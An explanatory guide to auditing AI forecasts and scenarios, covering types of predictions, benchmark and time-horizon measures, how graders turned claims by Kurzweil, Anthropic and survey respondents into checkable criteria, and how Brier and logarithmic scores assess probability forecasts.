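# How to audit forecasts and scenarios about AI: accuracy, bias and omissions

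## What AI forecasts and scenarios claim, and what it means to check them

An AI forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a future date, or how they will affect economies, laws and states. A scenario is a connected story of how such events could unfold, which its authors may or may not think likely. Researchers, companies, betting markets and governments produce both, and officials use them to plan. For example, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates earlier scenarios that government departments had used to stress-test their policies.

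Auditing a forecast means systematically comparing it with what happened or, if its date has not yet passed, examining the reasoning behind it. In both cases, the auditor first identifies what kind of statement the forecaster made, because people use the word "prediction" for several kinds that need different checks.

### Five kinds of statement

The simplest forecast to check is a probability with a date. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel of AI experts in LEAP, its monthly survey, how likely it was that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a handful of famously hard problems in mathematics) by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but the top quarter of the panel gave 81% or more and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less. One outcome can't show whether a forecast of 60% was right, because the forecaster also gave the event a 40% chance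 of not happening. The check therefore needs many forecasts. About six in ten of the events to which a forecaster gave 60% should happen, and forecasters call that agreement calibration.

Other forecasts give a quantity and a range. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stated in May 2025 that AI could push overall unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He attached no probability to the range, so we can't tell how much an outcome of 8% would count against his forecast. And because he said "could", his statement, read strictly, would not be false even if unemployment never changed. A range becomes a proper forecast when its author states the probability that the true value will fall inside it, such as 90%.

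A conditional forecast gives the chance of one thing if another happens. For example, *AI 2040*, a scenario from the non-profit forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) would have come in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. In the story, they act and delay it until 2040. If the real governments also act, the condition fails and nobody can grade the 2030 date. Prediction markets deal with this by refunding the bets.

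A correct conditional forecast can be mistaken for a claim about causes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives an example from American politics. A good forecaster asked in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026 may well say yes, because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and could last into 2027. That answer is correct as a conditional forecast, but it gives no reason to think that voting for Democrats harms the economy. Measuring causes would require rerunning history with a single change. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are doing this in Freeciv, a strategy game, where they can load an old save, change one thing and play on. Real AI policy can't be rerun, so a claim about what a policy caused remains much harder to audit than a claim about what would accompany it.

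Some scenarios describe what their authors consider likely. The best known is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a story of AI progress with specific dates. Its authors call it their "best guess" and say their goal is predictive accuracy. In the central part of the story, AI systems go during 2027 from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The authors think this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, which means it could take from ten weeks to five years.

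Finally, some organisations publish a set of scenarios and decline to say how likely any of them is. The Government Office for Science offers five, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slackens, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For the original version, the office combined two extreme outcomes for each of five major uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations, and removed incoherent ones until 13 remained. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, not the five they thought most probable. The share of scenarios with a given outcome is therefore not its probability, and the fact that AI progress slows in two of the five current scenarios doesn't imply a 40% chance of a slowdown.

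But such reports usually contain ordinary forecasts too. Besides its five scenarios, the office lists findings it expects to hold generally, including that AI capabilities will keep increasing and that a few large companies will still dominate the frontier towards 2030. An auditor can grade those findings, despite the foreword's disclaimer that scenarios are not predictions.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

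Most AI forecasts that anyone can grade are about scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and over time. Forecasters often ask about FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. When systems solve nearly all the tasks in a benchmark, researchers call it saturated, and it becomes little use for distinguishing between strong systems.

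Forecasters like benchmarks because someone publishes the scores, but people can misinterpret them. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the saturation of FrontierMath, it described this as AI solving, unaided, a typical problem that might occupy a mathematics PhD student for several days. The score answers the question about the benchmark, but an auditor has to treat whether AI can do what a PhD student does as a separate question.

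An outsider also learns very little from a percentage on one test. The time horizon, a measure developed by the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), expresses performance in working time instead. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, largely in software, and runs AI systems on the same tasks. The systems tend to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50%. According to the Government Office for Science, which cites METR, the horizon for leading systems rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months. Forecasters can easily extend such a trend if the doubling time is steady.

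A twelve-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person twelve hours; the AI system may finish them in far less time. At a 50% horizon, the system fails half the time on tasks of that length, and its horizon at 80% success will be shorter. The Government Office for Science adds that the measure is specific to its tasks and does not imply the same autonomy in other kinds of work. An auditor therefore cannot check a forecast that AI will "do week-long tasks by 2028" unless it specifies which tasks and how reliably AI will do them.

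### Where the forecasts come from

Expert surveys give one questionnaire to many researchers, often asking what year AI will reach some milestone. Expert panels such as LEAP repeatedly ask their members new questions, so each member builds up a record of forecasts.

In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for events with fixed closing dates, and the organisers rank them by accuracy. People with a proven record in such contests are called superforecasters. Metaculus, an online platform that collects probabilities from its users, runs a tournament called the Metaculus Cup. On a prediction market, participants bet money, and observers read the price as a probability. AI systems now enter these contests. Partway through the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The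 author, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof that AI systems equal the best humans.

In scenario projects, small teams spend months on a single story or set of stories. Examples include the AI Futures Project and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank whose *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. Government foresight reports are similar, but civil servants write them to help other civil servants plan.

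Company statements are the least precise of these forecasts. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's second term. His forecast has a deadline and a rough probability, but people disagree about what would count as AGI, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the answer. That interest is a reason to check the forecast, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong. The same applies to forecasts by sceptics who have a reputation to protect.

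### Three questions

An audit asks whether the forecast was right, whether the errors leaned one way, and what the forecaster left out. The answers can differ.

Suppose an analyst forecasts in January the year-end scores for twelve benchmarks, each with a margin of five points either side. In December all twelve results fall inside the margins, so the analyst has done well on accuracy. But eleven of the twelve are above the analyst's central estimates. If errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, eleven or more results would be above the estimates only about three times in a thousand. This looks like bias, a consistent tendency to underestimate progress. A bias that is harmless over one year could push a ten-year forecast well outside its margin.

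Suppose also that developers had trained their systems on the test questions for three of the benchmarks, and that the analyst never considered this possibility. The forecasts for those three still came true, but partly because of the leaked questions, so the same method may fail next year if the benchmarks' owners replace them. The leak was a blind spot, a factor that mattered but that the forecaster did not consider at all. If the analyst had considered leaked questions and judged them unlikely, that would be an error of probability, which needs a different fix.

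The twelve results used to calculate the lean are not twelve separate pieces of evidence, because results in AI tend to move together. One good year for the technology raises scores on most benchmarks at once. Some of the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten defend forecasters on this ground and suggest treating the underestimates of AI progress between 2022 and 2026 as one large correlated miss. Others think something about AI makes the usual forecasting methods fail. Counting misses will not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how many there have been.

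An audit of omissions also has to allow for deliberate ones. CFG built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no factors, which allow 512 combinations, and cut these down to about ten. It dropped futures in which powerful open-weight models (systems whose trained parameters anyone can download) exist without large-scale misuse. CFG explains that it excluded this possibility "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay manageable. An auditor would therefore be wrong to call the omission an oversight. But a reader who skips the methodology and takes the scenarios as a survey of what may happen will get too negative a view of open-weight models.

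### Accuracy and usefulness

A scenario can be worth reading even if its course of events is improbable. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that there is value in working out a specific hypothesis, even an unlikely one. A story with ten independent elements, each 80% likely, comes true in full only about 11% of the time. Lifland gives the example of the AI systems' goals in the story. Any exact choice would have been improbable, but the writers made themselves choose one specific set of goals, to which he recalls giving perhaps 10 or 20%.

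Lifland explains that a scenario built by picking the most likely event at each step is likely to be calmer than the real future. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any single month, the most likely outcome is that nothing extraordinary happens, so the scenario would include no such events, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* still has too few strange events.

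The date in the title raises a similar problem. When the scenario came out, 2027 was roughly the authors' modal year for the arrival of superhuman AI, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the years by which they gave it an even chance, were later, as happens when a forecaster sees a long tail of possible late dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text, suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast" case, meaning that things would go more slowly about four times in five. If 2027 ends without superhuman AI, the title will look wrong, but that will be much weaker evidence against the probabilities the authors actually held.

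The authors expect such a story to be wrong, but they argue that writing it is useful because filling in the whole picture raises questions nobody had asked. They compare the exercise to the American military gaming out a war over Taiwan. Lifland says the team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which the world slows AI development for more than a few months, but could not find political assumptions that made it realistic. Their failure is informative about how hard a long pause would be, or at least how hard the authors think it would be, regardless of when superhuman AI arrives.

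Authors can use usefulness as an excuse, claiming foresight when events match their scenario and calling it a thought experiment when they don't. Auditors can guard against this by holding each document to the claim its authors made on publication. The AI Futures Project said that *AI 2027* aimed at predictive accuracy, so its wrong predictions count as errors. The group's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, so a fair grader will weigh an error before that date more heavily than one after it. *AI 2040* is, in its authors' words, "a recommendation, not a prediction", so it would not be a failed forecast if governments ignored the plan. The authors do say that the plan is plausible enough to aim for, and a critic can test that claim.

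## Turning a prediction into something that can be graded

Most forecasters do not say what would prove them wrong. An auditor has to turn their books, interviews and posts into separate claims and write resolution criteria, the rules for settling each claim as true or false. The choices made at every step can completely change the verdict. People who checked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions have reported success rates ranging from 7% to 86%.

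### From text to a graded list

The auditor should choose a rule for collecting claims before looking at how they turned out. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, for example, Holden Karnofsky describes asking the consultancy Arb Research to find predictions by the mid-20th-century science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb gathered 475 files covering about a third of their non-fiction, searched them by pattern-matching and by hand, and kept the predictions that related to technology.

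Without a rule like this, auditors tend to collect whatever predictions caught their attention. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly round-up, uses a convenience sample. It found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated progress, but warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasters in general.

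The next step is to split compound claims. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be "in the works". Karnofsky lists this as one correct prediction, but it contains two claims, and whether the second is correct depends on how much planning counts as "in the works". Splitting also affects how much each topic counts toward the score. If a forecaster writes ten sentences about virtual reality and two about medicine, grading each sentence separately will produce a score that is mostly about virtual reality.

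Each claim then needs a date, a measure and a threshold. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020) graded predictions he had made two years earlier. He had dated them as "by" a given date, "no earlier than" a given date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049. Few forecasters date their predictions this clearly. Most of the science fiction writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Some of them may count as wrong only because Arb guessed too early a date.

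Brooks graded his own predictions, but an auditor should use several outside graders who work separately. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers graded 172 statements from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Each received the statements in a different random order, so volunteers who stopped early did not all leave the same ones ungraded. Eight experts separately rated 100 forecasts from a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that Muehlhauser (2016) discusses in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

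When graders disagree, the wording of the claim is often the cause. In a later exercise, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers graded predictions from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The most common grade for a prediction about cochlear implants was 1, but many people gave it 4 or 5, so an auditor who published only the average of about 2.5 would hide the disagreement. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* traces the split to the phrases "very effective" and "widely used", which the graders seem to have understood differently.

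The scale also had a middle grade for "cannot decide". Auditors need one, because otherwise they have to guess what a vague claim meant, and their guesses end up in the forecaster's record. Slightly more than 10% of the verdicts on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were "cannot decide".

### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

In a March 2025 post about its recommendations to the White House, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI", systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In the autumn of 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to make this prediction precise enough to be proved wrong. Its author thinks the prediction is very unlikely to come true.

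Anthropic's wording varied. The recommendations themselves said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and the essay by Amodei that the post cited was weaker still. Redwood Research settled on a reading of about a 50% chance. It then replaced the comparison with Nobel Prize winners, which nobody can test directly, with three things that powerful AI should be able to do:

- automate AI research and development fully or almost fully
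- do the same for the remote part of scientific research at most individual companies, in most relevant fields
- automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The article takes "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year but, to be generous, allows the first half. If AI systems at the start of July 2027 obviously can't do any of the three, the prediction is false. The tests are about capability, so an unreleased system could pass them. Outsiders might then have to wait for the evidence, although Redwood Research expects that AI company employees could judge the first test fairly easily.

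These criteria define failure much more clearly than success. If AI fully automates AI research by June 2027 but still can't do most office jobs, the prediction would not be clearly false, and Anthropic's supporters and critics could argue about whether it was true. A complete set of criteria would specify how many of the three tests must be met for the prediction to count as true.

Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%, mainly because it would require progress far above existing trends. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, the outcome will favour a 6% forecast over a 50% forecast by less than two to one, since its probability was 94% under the first forecast and 50% under the second. If powerful AI does arrive, the outcome will favour the 50% forecast by about eight to one. A missed deadline would therefore be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's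 judgement, as the article acknowledges, though its author would still want the company to admit the miss.

It would be better to have something to check earlier. Amodei had made one short-term prediction, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure, but does not offer another. This is questionable, because a share of code is most naturally a share of lines. Redwood Research also dislikes the measure, with good reason, because Anthropic's employees reported that its AI model Claude sped them up by only 20–40% when it was probably writing most of their committed code. But even an uninformative measure may be the one the forecaster used, so the auditor should grade the literal claim, after specifying whose code it covers, and comment on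 productivity separately.

Since Anthropic had published no milestones for 2026, Redwood Research worked some out by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027*. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, AI systems would have to succeed more often than not at day-long engineering tasks inside AI companies by March 2026, at two-week tasks by June and at tasks of many months by September. Redwood Research itself expected AI in December 2026 to be roughly where this timeline puts it in March 2026.

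As of early October 2026 the prediction is still open, and progress has been faster than Redwood Research expected. The article projected that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 16 hours at the end of 2026, but it was already 12 hours in February. Redwood Research's rule of thumb is to halve METR's figure for tasks inside AI companies, which gives six hours, not far short of the March milestone. The later milestones are much steeper. Anthropic reported in September 2026, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. That is far from full automation, but the share rose quickly and the deadline is almost nine months away.

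### How the grader changes the grade

Kurzweil has claimed success rates of 94% (102 of 108 predictions) and 86% (127 of 147). The volunteers who graded his predictions for 2009 concluded that he could not claim more than 50%. *Assessing Kurzweil* says his self-assessment was very poor but still calls him an acceptable forecaster, because his predictions were not fifty-fifty guesses and even 30% correct would be much better than chance.

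In an essay on futurists, the programmer Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list that an admirer had cited for the 86% figure, and found that 7% of the predictions were accurate. He thinks futurists get their high scores by making vague predictions and taking credit for anything similar, and by making many predictions and counting only the ones that came true.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 show how much a forecaster's score depends on the way grades are combined. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the assessors judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on 10%. Luu pointed out that these are percentages of all the grades given, not of the 105 predictions. Some assessors skipped predictions, so predictions graded by more people counted for more.

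*Dan Luu on futurist predictions* re-tallies the grades for Kurzweil's predictions after removing nine assessors who left large gaps. Of the 105 predictions, 3 count as true if the average grade must round to "true", 6 if the median grade must be "true", and 14 if "true" only has to be the most common grade. Kurzweil's success rate therefore ranges from 3% to 13%, depending on how the same grades are combined.

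The same post objects to Luu's view that a prediction is false if it isn't fully true as written. A prediction for 2010 that comes true in 2011 is technically a miss, but a very different one from a prediction for 1965 that still hasn't come true. An auditor can record both whether each claim was right by its date and how late the event came.

#### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as humans. For each milestone, the researchers gave the number of years until they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI would have reached it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, graded the answers in February 2023. It judged that AI had met 10 of the milestones, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15. The researchers had expected about 9. Their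 Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, was 0.21. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

The score was 0.19 until a reader's comments persuaded the grader to change two verdicts. One milestone was to beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft. AI had beaten professionals more than half the time, but had beaten the champion Serral only when he played under heavy restrictions, so the grader changed the verdict to unmet. The other milestone was to explain an AI's moves in a computer game. The grader played Scrabble with ChatGPT, found that it explained its moves well, and changed the verdict to met.

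The score got noticeably worse after this seemingly trivial change, even though the number of milestones met was still 10. Rethink Priorities had rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the researchers had stated. That made StarCraft a 50% forecast, which adds 0.25 to the total whether AI succeeds or fails. The milestone on explaining moves became a 10% forecast, so its contribution rose from 0.01 to 0.81 when it was counted as met. Averaged over 32 milestones, that increase worsens the score by 0.025, which is the whole shift. This shift, which resulted from a few games of Scrabble and similar tests, removed about 40% of the researchers' advantage over someone who always says 50%.

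In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the same survey with the help of three judges. He used the year by which the researchers gave each milestone an even chance of being met. He found they had expected six milestones too early and six too late, and called the overall result "just right". He also counted one more milestone as met than Rethink Priorities had, writing a high school history essay. Rethink Priorities had rejected it because the essay had to earn high marks, and one teacher had given two of ChatGPT's essays 9 out of 20 or lower.

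The researchers had given this milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2023, and Alexander singles out that forecast as exactly right. But the rounding rule turned it into a 10% forecast. If Rethink Priorities had accepted the essay, the forecast would have been one of the worst errors in its grading, and the Brier score would have worsened to about 0.24.

Even a milestone that both graders accepted caused disagreement. It required AI to write code for algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting lists, when "given only" a description and some examples. One reviewer objected that the AI had seen quicksort in its training data. Rethink Priorities replied that "given" referred to what the system receives after training. Both readings are reasonable, so the milestone should have specified one when it was written in 2016.

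The survey also asked some researchers for the chance of a milestone within a fixed number of years, and these answers were inconsistent with the dates given for the same milestone. Researchers gave a median of ten years until a 50% chance of AI writing a top-forty song, but put the chance at 27.5% when asked about the next ten years. An auditor who graded only the fixed-year answers would be grading much more cautious forecasts.

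A good grade may also be luck. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, and the new panel expected AI to play poker at World Series level in 2027, although Alexander's judges agreed that it had already done so in 2019. Alexander suspects that researchers tend to say a hard-sounding task is a certain number of years away whenever they are asked, and that this number happened to be about right in 2016.

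#### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. Among predictions about events at least 30 years ahead, Arb judged 44% of Asimov's, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's to be correct. These figures exclude ambiguous cases and change a good deal if the auditor counts those as wrong or as right.

| Writer | Correct / incorrect / ambiguous | Ambiguous left out | Ambiguous counted as wrong | Ambiguous counted as right |
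|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Asimov's rate rises to 83% for difficult predictions about technology with a definite date, but only six of those remain after excluding the ambiguous ones. Karnofsky calls the three records together "fine", but admits that he has no clear standard for that judgment and relied on his own sense of how hard the predictions were.

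Luu disagrees with the general conclusion. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, graded their statements as written, and found that none of those he could score got more than 10% right. He accuses Karnofsky of rounding up, for example by counting Kurzweil's "weakly true" predictions as true.

Kurzweil is the only person on both Luu's and Arb's lists, so Luu's figures do not contradict Arb's figures for Asimov or Clarke. The two also use different standards, which can change the results considerably. When Luu grades nine predictions by the software engineer Steve Yegge, about half are correct as written, but seven or eight are correct if Yegge gets credit for being right about the direction of change. An auditor who publishes both scores serves readers placing a bet, who need the strict one, as well as those planning for a general trend, who may prefer the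 looser one.

### Reporting what people actually predicted

An auditor can also misread the question that forecasters were answering. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake with its LEAP panel in 2025. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match for reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

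Outside readers objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose two panellists both expect 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario, but one is 51% sure of that figure and the other is 99% sure. Both would answer 30%, and nobody could tell from that answer how likely either of them thinks slow progress is. The expected vote share would match that probability only if the whole panel were certain to vote the same way and each panellist averaged over the possible results.

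The institute asked in this way because no official statistic will show whether progress was "rapid". It planned to have the panel judge this later. The mistake was in the reporting, and the institute had corrected it by December 2025. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also complained that none of the options suited people who expected very little progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. One critic thought this was far too much for the slowest option, while some panellists thought AI could already do it. If readers differ this much about what a description means, a shared vote in 2030 will not fully settle what happened.

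### Measures that break before the date

A forecast can be clear even though the measure it relies on is flawed. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, was a popular subject for AI forecasts. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so a forecast of the score may come true or fail for reasons unrelated to programming ability.

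A company can also stop using a measure. OpenAI used to rate its models on persuasion, one of the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. It removed the category in 2025, so any forecast of the rating for the end of that year could no longer be graded.

Other measures are unreliable at the level a forecast predicts. Redwood Research suggested checking its 2026 milestones against METR's time horizons, and two-week tasks inside a company would correspond to a horizon of about 160 hours. But METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

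Cancelling the affected questions is the simplest response, but it can distort the record. Benchmarks often become useless because AI has improved faster than their designers expected, so cancelling would remove some of the cases in which forecasters had predicted too little progress. It's safer to agree at the start on a particular version of the benchmark, a substitute in case it fails, and a person who will decide if the substitute fails too. The auditor should also report how many questions were cancelled and what forecasters had predicted for them.

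### Hindsight and the choice of forecasters

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, once you know the outcome. It can make a correct prediction look obvious, or make a vague sentence from decades ago look like a description of something that exists today. Luu mentions people who credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin, because he talked about a future system of accounting for wealth based on energy. That system doesn't resemble Bitcoin.

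Hindsight is a particular problem when auditors judge how difficult a prediction was. They have to judge difficulty because a success rate means little without it. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, has won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by taking the safe side against people with unrealistic opinions. Arb rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to go on, but its scorers were guessing what had seemed obvious half a century earlier. In 1964 Clarke predicted that satellites would let us contact our friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb first rated this as difficult and later lowered it to 3, and Karnofsky disagreed.

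One remedy is to have people use documents from the time to rate how difficult each prediction was, without knowing which ones came true. For new forecasts, the auditor can write the resolution criteria and record what other people expect before the outcome is known. As another precaution, Luu avoided reading other evaluations until he had almost finished his own.

The choice of forecasters can bias an audit before any grading starts. People who became famous because a bold prediction came true will have at least one impressive success. Karnofsky chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein partly because they were famous for entertaining fiction, and he took their names from a common phrase, the "Big Three" of science fiction, without searching for good or bad records. Luu took his futurists from a Wikipedia list for the same reason. But when they all did badly, he added some accurate forecasters from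 memory to see what they did differently. He acknowledges that this could introduce bias, which makes his advice on how to forecast well less secure than his finding that the futurists did badly.

Leaving out hedged predictions can have a similar effect. A commenter on *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* noticed that Luu criticises futurists for being too certain, but refuses to grade predictions that something "may" happen. These predictions, like Amodei's statement that AI "could" raise unemployment, can't turn out false, but excluding them makes any forecaster who made them look more certain than they were.

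Auditors also make ordinary mistakes, so they should publish their data. Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it corrected because of them. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded that experts' predictions about when AI would arrive were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this finding came from an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and both men agreed.

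## How probability forecasts are scored

Once an auditor has determined which events happened, they can grade the forecaster's probabilities with a scoring rule. This is a formula that calculates a penalty from each stated probability and its outcome, so lower scores are better.

The formula only works with numbers, and many official forecasts contain only words. In the National Academies' *Forecasting and Anticipatory Thinking* (2018), the psychologist Barbara Mellers explains that nobody can score phrases such as "we assess" or "medium confidence" for accuracy. Sorting probabilities into coarse categories also loses information. Her team rounded probabilities to seven categories, using forecasts from tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran between 2011 and 2015. Rounding increased error by about 1–2% for forecasters overall, but by 6–40% for superforecasters, who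 had been making good use of finer distinctions.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Metaculus points out in an analysis of its own AI questions that someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

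Suppose a forecaster gives five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. The forecaster gives five others a 20% chance, and one of them happens. In each group, four forecasts score 0.04 and one scores 0.64, so the average is 0.16. A forecaster who said 50% for all ten would have scored 0.25.

Another version of the score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure. The IARPA tournaments used this version, which runs from 0 to 2. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) also uses it, and gives the formula (C − 1)/C for the score of an uninformed judge who spreads probability equally over C possible answers. That score is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. An auditor therefore has to check which version produced a published score before comparing it with another.

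### Rewarding honest probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score has this property. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but says p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

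Some rules that look just as sensible are not proper. If the auditor averaged the gap between probability and outcome without squaring it, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. That rule would favour pundits who never express doubt. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% neither punishes nor rewards honesty, because 51% and 99% get the same grade.

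### The logarithmic score

The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who gave it 50% gets 0.69, one who gave it 1% gets 4.6, and one who called it impossible gets an infinite penalty.

Extra confidence in a wrong forecast raises the logarithmic penalty much more than the Brier score. If an event given a 99% chance does not happen, the Brier score is 0.980 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. At 99.9%, they are 0.998 and 6.9. The table shows the scores of five forecasters on the ten events above. All but the first consider the same five events likely and differ only in how confident they are.

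| Probabilities given | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for everything | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.20 | infinite |

The forecaster who says 99% and 1% does clearly better than a coin flip on the Brier score but clearly worse on the logarithmic score.

Real forecasts can also do well on one scoring rule and badly on another. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares several institutions' forecasts of solar flares a day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its logarithmic score was infinite because at least once it had given zero probability to what then happened. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic rule treats such a mistake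 as "an unforgivable sin".

Selten's objection is weaker for forecasts of catastrophes, where the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand may determine whether a government acts. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain why scoring rules give different results. They imagine users who each act when the forecast probability passes their own threshold. Every proper score is a weighted average of how well the forecast would have served these users. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to those near 0% and 100%.

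Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. The auditor should therefore choose the rule before seeing the outcomes. An auditor who chooses the logarithmic score should also warn forecasters about saying 0% or 100%.

### Calibration and discrimination

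A Brier score combines two abilities that an auditor may want to examine separately. One is calibration. The other, discrimination, is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The score breaks down as follows:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and equals b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened. Half of the ten events happened, so uncertainty is 0.25. To find miscalibration, the auditor groups the forecasts by stated probability, squares the gap between that probability and the share of events that happened in each group, and averages over the forecasts. For the forecaster who said 80% and 20%, those shares were exactly 80% and 20%, so miscalibration is 0. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall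 share. The gaps are 0.8 − 0.5 and 0.2 − 0.5, so discrimination is 0.09. The score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

A forecaster who says 50% for all ten events is equally well calibrated, because half of them happened. This forecaster's discrimination is 0, so the score stays at 0.25. Good calibration alone therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the particular events.

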